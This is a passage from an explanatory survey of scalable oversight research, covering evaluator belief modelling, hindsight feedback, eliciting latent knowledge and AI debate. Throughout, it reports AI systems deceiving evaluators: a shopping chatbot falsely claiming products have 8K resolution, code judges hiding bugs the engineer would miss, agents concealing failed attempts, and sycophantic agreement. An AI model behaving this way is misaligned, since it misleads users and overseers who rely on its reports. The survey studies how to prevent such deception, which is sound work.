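Accounting for beliefs restored the best policy in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the CUDA success to luck, since the ambiguity is present there too, so the theory explains only the two NumPy results. Because the method learned from the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct runs, the experiment does not show how many human comparisons the method would need.

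A developer who models the evaluator's beliefs correctly can still end up worse off than one who ignores them if the feedback fits more than one return function. Lang and colleagues give a case where optimizing some of the return functions that fit leads to a worse policy than maximizing J_obs. They suggest looking for training methods that are cautious when several objectives fit the feedback.

### When the belief model is slightly wrong

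Nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 covers small errors in the assumed beliefs when there is no ambiguity. If the assumed belief matrix is off by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, the error in the inferred returns is at most ρ times the size of G times a factor that depends on B and Γ. This also limits the loss from optimizing the inferred returns.

The factor can be large. In the two-job example with equal jobs, if v is 4 and the evaluator gives the second job a 60% chance of having followed, the logged job looks worth 6.4. A developer who assumes 50% infers that v is 4.27, which is 7% too high but does no harm.

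In the NumPy example, suppose the evaluator trusts a bare log only 10%. The evaluator then values the log at 0.5, and dividing by 0.1 gives the correct value of 5 for a quiet installation. A developer who assumes a trust of 13% gets about 3.8, which is less than the value of 4 for a verbose success, so training goes back to favoring needless reporting. At a true trust of 90%, the same error of three percentage points would not change which behavior training favors. The less likely the evaluator considers an event after seeing an observation, the more precisely the developer must know the evaluator's beliefs to work out the event's value.

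*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* relaxes the requirement by replacing beliefs about entire runs with beliefs about features, such as how many jobs the agent finished. A run's return is then the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by how much the evaluator cares about that feature. With two equal jobs, the only feature is the number done, and the evaluator reads the log as 1.5 jobs. With two unrelated jobs, there are two features, and the log shows them only in one fixed mixture. The paper calls a belief model complete when no ambiguity is left, which holds if the evaluator's beliefs about the observations span all the combinations of features that can occur.

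The second relaxation lets the developer use the wrong features, provided the model is broad enough. A model covers the true one if it can represent every pair of returns and feedback that the true one allows. If the covering model is also complete, the developer can use it in place of the true one. In the example, a model with separate values for the two jobs covers an evaluator who values them equally, because it can set both values to v. But the model isn't complete with this log, so the developer would need observations that separate the two jobs. A broader model is more likely to cover the true one, but it needs more varied feedback to be complete.

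The paper proves that coverage holds when a linear translation turns the model's features into the evaluator's and preserves what the evaluator believes about each observation. Large language models may already contain features that translate in this way, and the paper proposes adapting these models to achieve coverage. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper has no experiments.

### Knowing where feedback is unreliable

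A developer may not know what evaluators believe but may still know which questions they get wrong. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studied how much such flags could help. On a fraction α of questions, the feedback departs from an even split by ε. The right answers to those questions depend on which of two possible worlds the system is in. Guessing the wrong world costs γ, and the aim is to bring the expected loss down to η. With perfect flags, Gaikwad's bound says that enough questions are

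(1/(2αε²)) · log(γ/η).

When 10% of questions are affected and ε = 0.2, reducing the loss a hundredfold requires drawing 576 questions on average to find enough flagged ones. The evaluator has to judge only the flagged ones, about 58.

For a learner without flags, Gaikwad proved that after n questions the loss can still be at least

(γ/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε).

At these settings κ is 0.339, so a hundredfold reduction needs at least 95 questions. That is fewer than the 576 that suffice with flags, so the two results don't show that flags reduce the number of questions needed. The proof also lets the learner inspect each question before deciding whether to ask about it, so the lower bound applies to a learner with flags as well.

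A more serious problem is that the assumptions make the two worlds impossible to tell apart. In the first world, evaluators favor the better answer to an affected question 70% of the time. In the second, the opposite answer is better, and evaluators favor it 30% of the time. They choose the same answer 70% of the time in both worlds, so no number of labels can show which world is real. The figure of 576 follows if evaluators are right 70% of the time in both worlds, but then the flagged feedback is noisy rather than misleading, and a majority vote would work. This single-author working paper proposes simulations but reports no results from them.

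Flags are still useful if the developer can learn the sign of the error from them. The earlier evaluator had D = 0.6 on 90% of questions and −0.4 on the rest. If the developer knows exactly which questions have negative D, reversing the verdicts on those questions makes correct answers optimal on every question.

Imperfect flags help much less. Suppose the evaluator misjudges 10% of questions, and the flags catch 90% of those but also wrongly mark 10% of the questions it judges correctly. Each group of flagged questions then makes up 9% of all questions. Reversing every flagged verdict corrects the first group but makes the verdicts in the second group wrong. Together with the 1% that the flags missed, this leaves the optimized policy wrong on 10% of questions, the same as without flags.

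Leaving flagged questions out of training is safer. If a system keeps its starting accuracy on those questions, one that began at 95% everywhere reaches 98.1% instead of falling to 90%, and one that began at 50% reaches 90%, the same as without flags. How much a developer should rely on a doubtful flag therefore depends on how accurate the system already is.

### Scoring a forecast after the event

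The developer needs no model of the evaluator's beliefs if the truth eventually comes out. Suppose a system reports a probability q that something will happen, and training later penalizes it by the Brier score, (q − o)², where o is 1 if it happened and 0 if not. If the system believes the probability is p, its expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is q = p. If a system assigns a probability of 70%, its expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting certainty. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

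Waiting for the outcome before scoring a forecast works only if the scoring rule gives the system its lowest expected penalty for reporting the probability it believes. If the penalty were the distance between the reported probability q and the outcome o (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), a system that believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so training would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

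The Brier score also rewards knowledge. If an event happens half the time, a system that always reports 50% averages a penalty of 0.25. A system that can tell which cases have a 90% chance and which have a 10% chance, and reports those probabilities, averages 0.09.

The argument holds only if the chance of seeing the outcome does not depend on what the outcome was. Suppose a treatment works with probability 0.7, and every success is recorded but only half the failures are. The report that scores best is then 0.7/0.85, or about 82%, instead of 70%, because only recorded cases are scored.

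The forecast must also not change the outcome. Suppose a project attracts more help when its forecast is good, so that a forecast of q gives it a 0.3 + 0.5q chance of success. A forecast of 60% would be accurate and have an expected penalty of 0.24. But the expected penalty for any q is 0.3 − 0.1q, which is lowest when the system forecasts certain success. That forecast is overconfident, because the project then succeeds only 80% of the time, but its expected penalty is 0.2.

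### Asking evaluators again once they know the result

Evaluators can judge advice after they have seen where it led, even though most advice isn't a forecast with a probability attached. *RLHS* compares training on ratings given straight after a conversation with training on ratings given in hindsight. Making real people act on bad advice would be slow and unethical, so a language model simulates what the user does next and how it turns out.

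The simulation doesn't need to be fully accurate. A user's own prediction of how a purchase will turn out depends on what the chatbot told them, so the chatbot can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. The simulated result of buying a given product doesn't depend on the sales talk, so describing the product falsely no longer improves the chatbot's rating. But the chatbot still influences which product the user buys. If the simulation overrates a product, training can reward the chatbot for recommending it, which introduces another kind of systematic error.

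In the main experiment, the chatbot sees a table listing the price and eight features of each of three products, and the user sees none of the features. The user has one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying an unsuitable product has a utility of −1. The utility of buying a suitable product is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B plays the users, judges pairs of conversations and simulates the results. Training uses 10,000 comparisons.

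For the chatbot Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the results were:

| Training method | Feedback | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with a reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, with a reward model | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, without a reward model | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, without a reward model | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The simulated users gave nearly perfect ratings, but their average utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71% of them bought something unsuitable, since no other result counts below zero. One chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a user that two products had 8K resolution when none did, while the version trained with hindsight said that none did. Hindsight training with PPO still reached a utility of 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, so a fairly crude simulation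 was enough.

The same paper then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. In each of ten scenarios, half the participants talked to the model trained on immediate feedback and half to the one trained with hindsight. Participants gave a first rating after deciding whether to buy a product. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

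| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the honest model. For the model trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with utility. This is strong evidence that people can't make up for the missing information by judging carefully on the spot. It is weaker evidence about training on real human feedback, because the training used simulated feedback and simulated outcomes. The participants also chose from a few set queries and received replies generated in advance.

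The honesty learned from hindsight feedback partly carried over to other tasks. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after training on immediate shopping feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

Evaluating in hindsight also misses some errors. In the human study, people who didn't buy anything learned nothing new, so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase would not be rated lower for it, even though that person could miss the full benefit of a suitable product. To catch this error, the evaluator would have to learn about the options the user turned down.

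Slow harm is another problem. The paper proves that an evaluator who sees N steps ahead can misjudge the difference between two runs by at most

γ^(N+1) · (reward range)/(1 − γ),

where γ is now the factor by which each further step counts for less. The proof assumes that the evaluator is otherwise noisily rational. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. If the consequences of advice take years to appear, the developer must either wait years or trust the simulation for longer.

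### Checking some answers against the facts

A developer can also give the evaluator the missing information for some answers. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few judgments based on full observation, which are harder to collect, with many that are easier to collect, as an alternative to modeling the evaluator's beliefs.

Random checks can make the best action also get the best rating, which suspicion alone could not do. In the CUDA example with a 10% chance of success, stopping after the drivers is best but never looks best without checks. Suppose that the penalty for concealment is 1, the suspicion is 50% and the evaluator rates runs numerically. If the evaluator inspects the machine after a random quarter of the bare logs, stopping gets an average rating of −1.25, a hidden attempt −1.38 and a visible attempt −2.5. Inspection raises the rating of a bare log if nothing was hidden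 and lowers it if an attempt was hidden, whereas suspicion lowers the rating in both cases.

When the chance of success is 50%, the evaluator would have to inspect more than two thirds of the bare logs to remove the incentive to hide errors. Deducting a further 17 points whenever an inspection finds concealment lowers that share to 10%. The deduction can be larger than the harm from concealment because it has to deter concealment even when checks are rare.

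An evaluator can check the claims in a written answer against documents. When Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment, accuracy rose only when the models had the full passage, which suggests that this can help. But they restored the passage to both the reward model and the trained model, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the better-informed reward.

How a reward is calculated from checked claims affects how much detail a system learns to include. Suppose a system could include ten claims in an answer. It is 99% sure of one, 90% sure of four and 60% sure of five. If the reward is the share of claims that the evidence supports, the answer with the highest expected reward, 99%, contains only the first claim. Including the five most certain claims gives 92%, and including all ten gives 76%, so training would make answers more accurate by removing nearly all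 their content.

A better reward adds 1 for each supported claim and subtracts λ for each unsupported one. Including a claim then raises the expected reward when its chance of passing the check is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 3 the threshold is 75%, so the best answer contains the top five claims. With λ = 1 the best answer contains all ten, of which about 2.4 are wrong on average. By setting λ, the developer explicitly chooses how to trade detail against accuracy.

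The evaluator's search also has to be able to find the evidence. Suppose it finds support for 95% of true claims on popular topics but only 40% on obscure ones. If a supported claim earns 1 and an unsupported claim loses λ = 3, a true claim about an obscure topic has an expected reward of 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.4. The system learns to leave such claims out even when it is certain of them. Letting the system supply its own sources would help when the search misses evidence, but the system could then choose documents that support a wrong answer. The check is most reliable when the system has no influence over which evidence the evaluator reads.

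## From questions the evaluator can check to questions it cannot

Hindsight ratings, delayed scores and spot checks all improve the reward on questions that come up in training. People will ask the finished system other questions, including some that nobody can check. Those answers aren't rewarded, so they depend on what the system learned in training, which may have given the same reward to more than one way of answering.

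In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrated this with a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planner uses the predictions to find actions that lead to good-looking footage. But some actions tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks good whatever is really happening. The prediction model may contain the information that the footage is false, and the developers would like to get this information by asking the model.

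Developers could train the system to answer questions about simple filmed scenes that people fully understand. The system could then earn a perfect score either by reporting what it has inferred about the scene or by predicting and reporting what a person watching the footage would believe. These answers differ only when the footage misleads people. Researchers call the problem of getting a system to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

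### Truthful answers and honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this problem in definitions and theorems. It calls an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the system considers most likely. It defines a system's beliefs as the probabilities in the system's model of its environment.

Their example is a football referee who must rely on his linesmen to judge offside. If he follows linesmen who are right 99% of the time, his calls are honest, but untruthful whenever the linesmen are wrong. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he thinks they have taken bribes and overrules a correct report, so his call is also honest but untruthful. The first referee lacked the correct information, while the second had it and misread it.

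Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that exclude both kinds of mistake. What the system observes must leave only one possible answer, which a 99% reliable report does not do, however capable the referee. The system must also perform close enough to the optimum under every change in its environment. By an earlier result of Richens and Everitt, a system that does this has a nearly correct model of what causes what. The true answer has a probability of 1 given the observations, so a system whose probabilities are off by 0.3 still gives it at least 70% and ranks it first. **Above some level of capability, the honest answers are therefore exactly the truthful ones.**

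The proof covers almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the circumstances and the answer affects only the reward. It leaves out forecasts that influence their own outcome, like the project forecast in the previous section.

Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when the system cannot always be right. Suppose an infallible video review checks every call, and the referee earns a reward for each correct one. The referee with 99% reliable linesmen does best by following them, and the suspicious referee expects to do best by calling what he believes. An infallible reviewer would give the right incentive on every question it reviewed, but this argument does not cover questions that are never reviewed or reviewers who make mistakes.

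### What the reward can depend on

Friedl and colleagues describe the system's situation with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show which variables influence which. The system's answer and its reward are variables, and the arrows into the answer show what information the system has when it answers.

In one of their diagrams, a system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects the measurements, so an arrow runs from sunshine to each of them. Arrows also run from the measurements and the question to the answer, and the reward depends on the measurements, the question and the answer. No arrow runs from sunshine to the reward because sunshine is latent, meaning that the developers do not observe it directly. They have no record of it, so they cannot reward the system for getting it right.

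Better instruments can make a latent variable observable. Astronomers had inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, but nobody had identified it by sight until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it in September 1846. In the diagram, the telescope adds an arrow from Neptune to Galle's decision.

An evaluator who sees the same data as the AI still cannot always judge its answers correctly. Suppose a drone navigates by camera and LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser, and streams both feeds to a human operator. The operator receives everything the drone does but cannot make sense of the LiDAR's cloud of points. The sizes and shapes of the objects around the drone are latent for both, but the drone is much better at inferring them. Unlike the log in the earlier installation examples, which left out the failure, the feeds are complete, but the operator may still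 reward wrong answers about the objects.

The model simplifies one part of the problem by assuming that the system and the developers divide the world into the same variables. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center called the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty. If a system's model contains nothing that corresponds to "offside", it is unclear what an honest answer about offside would be. The negative results that follow hold even without this complication.

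### Mistakes the system can predict

Friedl and colleagues also discuss a system that learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct and earns a reward when its verdict matches an engineer's. An evaluation simulator is a system that always gives the answer it expects the evaluator to judge true.

An evaluator's mistake is learnable if, given what the system sees, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. According to Theorem 5.1, **if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every fully capable system is an evaluation simulator, and therefore dishonest.**

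The system earns a reward only by matching the evaluator's verdict, so its best answer is the verdict the evaluator is most likely to give. When the evaluator's mistake is learnable, that verdict differs from the answer most likely to be true. A fully capable system models its environment accurately, so it believes the answer most likely to be true but gives the evaluator's likely verdict instead.

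Suppose the training data include 1,000 pieces of code with bugs. In 900, the bug is obvious, and the engineer always catches it. The other 100 have timing bugs, and the engineer misses 90 of those. A system that reports every bug matches the engineer's judgment 910 times. A system that reports the obvious bugs but says the code with timing bugs is correct matches it 990 times, so training favors the second system.

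The proof establishes dishonesty only on questions where the system can predict a mistake. On the 900 plain bugs, the simulator gives the same answers as an honest system. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the optimum, but a KL penalty or a short training run may keep the system from learning to misreport the timing bugs.

Now suppose the engineer still misses 90 of the 1,000 bugs, but at random. These errors do no harm, like the random errors in earlier sections, because the most likely verdict on every buggy piece of code is still "incorrect". The engineer's accuracy is the same in both cases, but D is −0.8 on the timing bugs in the first case and 0.82 on every buggy piece of code in the second.

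Whether a system can learn an evaluator's mistake also depends on what the system can distinguish. If it can detect bugs but can't tell what kind they are, the chance that the engineer missed any given bug is 9% as far as it can tell, so it does best by reporting every bug. If a more capable system can recognize timing bugs, the same labels reward it for hiding them. Labels that trained an earlier model to be honest may therefore train its successor to simulate the engineer.

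An evaluator's predictable mistakes do no harm if the correct verdict is still the most likely one. If the engineer missed only 40 of the 100 timing bugs, the system could predict where the misses would fall and would still do best by reporting the bugs. When a question has several possible answers, even an evaluator who is usually wrong can reward honesty. If the evaluator picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the right answer is approved most often. If the evaluator instead picks one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the error rate is still 60%, but that wrong answer is approved most often.

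Two experiments support the distinction between random and predictable errors, though neither involves an evaluator's reward. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. A model's score was the probability it gave the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave that solution and all the wrong ones the error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. A model with 474 million parameters scored 54.9% when the errors were unpredictable and 43.4% when a visible digit in the problem determined the error. The contrast held in models with up to 3 billion parameters.

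The correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the answer that the wrong rule produced, so the lower score does not mean that the model favored that rule. Krestnikov notes that the model may just have been less confident in the correct answer.

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models trained on problems with increasingly long numbers stayed robust in a further round of training when random numbers replaced up to 80% of the labels. When the data had similar accuracy, the models' own biased mistakes did more damage than random errors.

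### When every label in training is correct

The developers could respond by removing the timing bugs and training only on code that the engineer always judges correctly. A system that reports whether the code works would then earn every reward, but so would one that predicts the engineer's label, so the training data would not favor either. If someone later submitted code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, the first system would call it incorrect and the second would call it correct.

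Theorem 5.2 generalizes the example. It assumes that the reward follows the evaluator's best guess, and that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It also assumes that, as far as the developers know, training could return any system that is fully capable on the training questions. **Training may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.** To prove this, Friedl and colleagues consider a system that matches the evaluator as well as possible everywhere. This system does as well as an honest one during training, so training could return it.

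If the developers added a tester who catches timing bugs, they could put those bugs back into training with correct labels. A simulator would then have to predict the tester, so it would report timing bugs correctly, but it would still give wrong answers about anything the tester misses. Better evaluators therefore widen the range of questions that even a simulator answers correctly, but the theorem still applies as long as the evaluators make any mistakes.

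Developers can also select which labels to train on. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses only a small set of questions with known answers to train a predictor of when a weaker model's labels are reliable. A stronger model trained only on the labels that passed this filter did nearly as well as one trained on the true answers. Filtering brings the training labels closer to having no mistakes, which addresses Theorem 5.1. It doesn't address Theorem 5.2, because honest systems and simulators agree on the questions that pass the filter.

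Theorem 5.2 relies mainly on the assumption of indifference, which is that training may return any system that does perfectly on the training questions. If a simulator does perfectly on them, the conclusion follows almost at once. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that no feedback-based method that depends only on behavior can guarantee an honest system. But a learning algorithm that depends only on behavior can still favor some solutions over others, so it need not be indifferent. The theorem does show that correct labels alone do not guarantee honesty, so developers need some further reason to expect it.

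### Whether honesty is the simpler solution

The theorem also gives no probability that training will produce a simulator. Any learned rule could fail on new questions, but many work well. Honest answering may be easier to learn than simulation, which is one reason for optimism.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) argues that neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, so for a language model that already represents the intended concept, applying that concept may be simpler than learning all the evaluator's mistakes. The paper cites a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels corrected some of the labels' errors. The strong models corrected more errors after unsupervised training related to the task, which fits the idea that a familiar concept is easier to pick up.

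The strong models also copied some of the errors, which Harris and colleagues expect when an error follows a simple pattern. "Agree with the user" is a very simple rule, and it can explain a large share of a biased evaluator's verdicts.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers cases where predicting a human's answer is much simpler and faster than translating the system's own knowledge. One proposal was to reward systems whose answers vary more with their internal state, since a system that simulates the human might ignore details that people cannot see. But a simulator could use its internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that fit the footage, so its answers would vary without reporting anything it knew.

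Experiments on learning from easy questions do not settle which tendency is stronger. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes conflicting earlier results. In some, models trained on easy examples did almost as well on hard tests as models trained on hard examples, while in others, training on easy examples brought only minimal gains.

### Looking for the answer inside the model

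Theorem 5.2 concerns training based only on a model's behavior. Developers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights chosen to separate true statements from false ones. If a probe trained on easy statements also worked on hard ones, developers could use it to distinguish honest answers from simulated ones.

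Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this along with several methods that use no labels. They trained the easy-to-hard probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, whose labels are beyond dispute. One test was to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. They then added to each problem a line in which a professor endorsed one of the two answers, chosen at random.

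Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included the professor's opinion. Adding punctuation to one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the grammatical tense by less than 2. A cue about what a person believed therefore misled the methods most easily, and this is the information an evaluation simulator would use. On a set of politicians' statements, all but one family of methods followed political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy.

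The same kind of probe did better at telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one in 87% of pairs, although it was trained only on comparisons of numbers. With the smaller 8B model, it did so in 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. No other method exceeded 75% when at least 99% of its training examples were safe.

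These tests measure whether a signal for truth carries over to harder questions, not what a system learns to say when an evaluator rewards it. Canavan and colleagues used models without further training and did not let them reason before answering. They also needed the true answers to score the results, and they point out that a method could fail unnoticed on questions nobody can check.

Putting a probe's output into the reward would recreate the original problem. The probe would become part of the evaluator, and if it made predictable mistakes, training could reward the system for producing activations that the probe misreads.

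Developers could instead train a system to report on itself. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), models that learned to admit simple mistakes also became more honest about hidden objectives in quite different settings. Those objectives came from the prompt, so the result may not extend to objectives acquired in training. A model must also be able to describe its objective. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B gave unreliable answers to 22 yes-or-no questions about its objectives and behavior, both before and after training that gave it a known hidden objective. Lie detectors trained on such self-reports may be unreliable too.

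### Asking the system to imagine a better evaluator

Harris and colleagues try to use a system's ability to predict evaluators. They add a description of the evaluator to each training example, then ask the system to answer for an evaluator who is harder to mislead than any in training.

In their arithmetic experiment, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. Pointing out a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned s points, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and measured how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time the description was of an evaluator with no suggestibility. The averages over nine runs were:

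| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The first column appears to be a share of all answers, since the untrained model's two figures add up to 100%. The average for correct descriptions combines six runs that learned to respond strongly to the description with three that stayed sycophantic.

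The reward explains much of this pattern. If s is spread evenly over its range, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, the same as correcting it. A system without information about s therefore can't raise its average reward by changing its behavior. With the description, it can learn to correct the user when s is below 1 and agree when s is above 1. Half the evaluators in training rewarded honesty, so the strict evaluator in the test only extended a pattern from training.

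Their other experiment had no such examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses to political questions that all had a progressive or conservative slant, each with a description of that slant. When asked afterwards for unbiased responses, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same responses without descriptions. The original model scored 82.0% on the same request before this training, so the descriptions recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost by training on the slanted responses alone. The grader was a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the training responses, so Harris and colleagues take the scores to show only the direction of the effect.

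## When the winning argument in a debate is the true one

In a debate, one AI system defends an answer, a second tries to show what is wrong with it, and the evaluator judges between them. The evaluator only has to settle the last small point on which the systems still disagree, so it doesn't need to recognize a correct answer.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, but both systems may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, a developer can use the answers without running the debates.

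Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and the judge prefers Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change with every statement, but the reward depends only on the final opinion.

Let W(y) be the chance that a debater who opens with answer y wins when both sides argue as well as they can. The endpoint criterion now applies to W instead of the judge's first impression, so it requires every opening with the highest W to be correct. A wrong answer can start out much more persuasive than a correct one and still have a low W if a short reply can discredit it.

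### The argument for honesty

Suppose Alice gives a wrong answer and supports it with reasons. Either one of the reasons is false or they don't support the answer. Bob points to the fault, and Alice has to defend that point with further reasons, which must again contain a fault. Each exchange narrows the dispute, until the judge can check what remains and decides against Alice. If Alice can foresee this, she does best to give the right answer from the start.

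Bob has to refute only one of Alice's points, however many she makes. A debate therefore follows a single path through all the possible arguments and replies, so it can be short even when the full case for an answer is enormous.

The argument assumes that both sides play optimally. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute, so Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both. Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Both systems might become honest and lose the ability to expose lies, and one could then return to lying and win for a while. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that rules this out, and they had no firm argument that nearly optimal play is nearly honest.

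The judge must also be right about the final point. If the judge makes predictable mistakes there, Alice can steer the debate towards them, a problem covered in the next section.

The remaining assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They regard it as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings. Bob has to find a lie before he can refute it, and his ability to find it was simply assumed in the argument above.

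### When the parties can hide evidence but not invent it

Economists found a similar result much earlier. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between interested parties gives a decision maker all the relevant facts. The parties in their model can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. When there is only one party, the decision maker has to be skeptical and know what that party could have disclosed, as in the disclosure argument above. When the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, even a naive decision maker can reach the decision that full information would support.

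Suppose a buyer sets a price by taking the evidence she has seen at face value. The seller wants a high price and a rival wants a low one. If the evidence so far makes the price too high, the rival gains by showing the rest, and if it makes the price too low, the seller does. So one of them has a reason to disclose more unless the price is already the one that all the evidence supports.

This wouldn't work if both parties wanted a high price. Irving and colleagues keep their game zero-sum for the same reason. If both systems could win together, they could agree on a lie.

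Their one experiment also used evidence that the debaters could select but not fake. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, two debaters who saw the whole image each committed to a digit, one true and one false, and took turns revealing pixels, three each. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

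Milgrom and Roberts's result requires a decision maker who can take in all the evidence once it is disclosed. But debate is also meant for questions whose evidence is far too long to read, and debaters can make false statements.

### What the complexity result shows

To find out how far debate could extend a judge's reach, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without help, H can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If a system proposes solutions, H can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check, the class known as NP. When Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement that survives every reply. Over many turns the condition for Alice to win on question q becomes

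∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Alice has an opening x₀ such that, whatever Bob's reply x₁, she has an answer x₂, and so on until H accepts. If the number of turns can grow polynomially, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are 7 primes among the numbers from 0 to 15, when there are 6. Bob asks her to split the count, and she says 4 for the numbers up to 7, which is right, and 3 for the rest, which is one too many. Bob disputes the 3, so Alice splits it into 1 prime from 8 to 11 and 2 from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the 2, and after two more splits Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks only whether 15 is prime and whether a few sums are correct. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, the dispute would take 100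 splits.

**The theorem shows that debate can settle questions beyond the judge's own ability, but it does not show that this holds for human judges.** It assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and who can be different for each problem, and it gives both debaters unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob had to count the primes himself to know which half to dispute. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect systems that can be trained in practice to solve every problem in PSPACE.

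Splitting also fails for random processes. If Alice reports how a simulation with random noise turned out, she can choose noise that looks plausible at every step but adds up to an extremely unlikely result.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how many bits of a debate the judge must read. They represent a computation as a circuit of two-input logic gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, either accepts her result or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate Bob named, then that gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

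The debaters can argue about the judge's own calculation in the same way. This extends the result to all of PSPACE, with a number of bits that grows only as the logarithm of the question's length. For an input of a million bits, 20 is the minimum for any question that depends on every bit. The paper gives around 20 as the figure for any problem of that length, but the proof guarantees only that 43 are enough if the judge's calculation takes a trillion gates.

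The judge uses most of these bits just to find where to look, then checks a single gate. The result shows how little time the judge needs, but it doesn't measure the debaters' effort, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues again assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. They leave open whether the judge's work stays this small when the debaters' computing power is limited.

### Flaws that nobody can find

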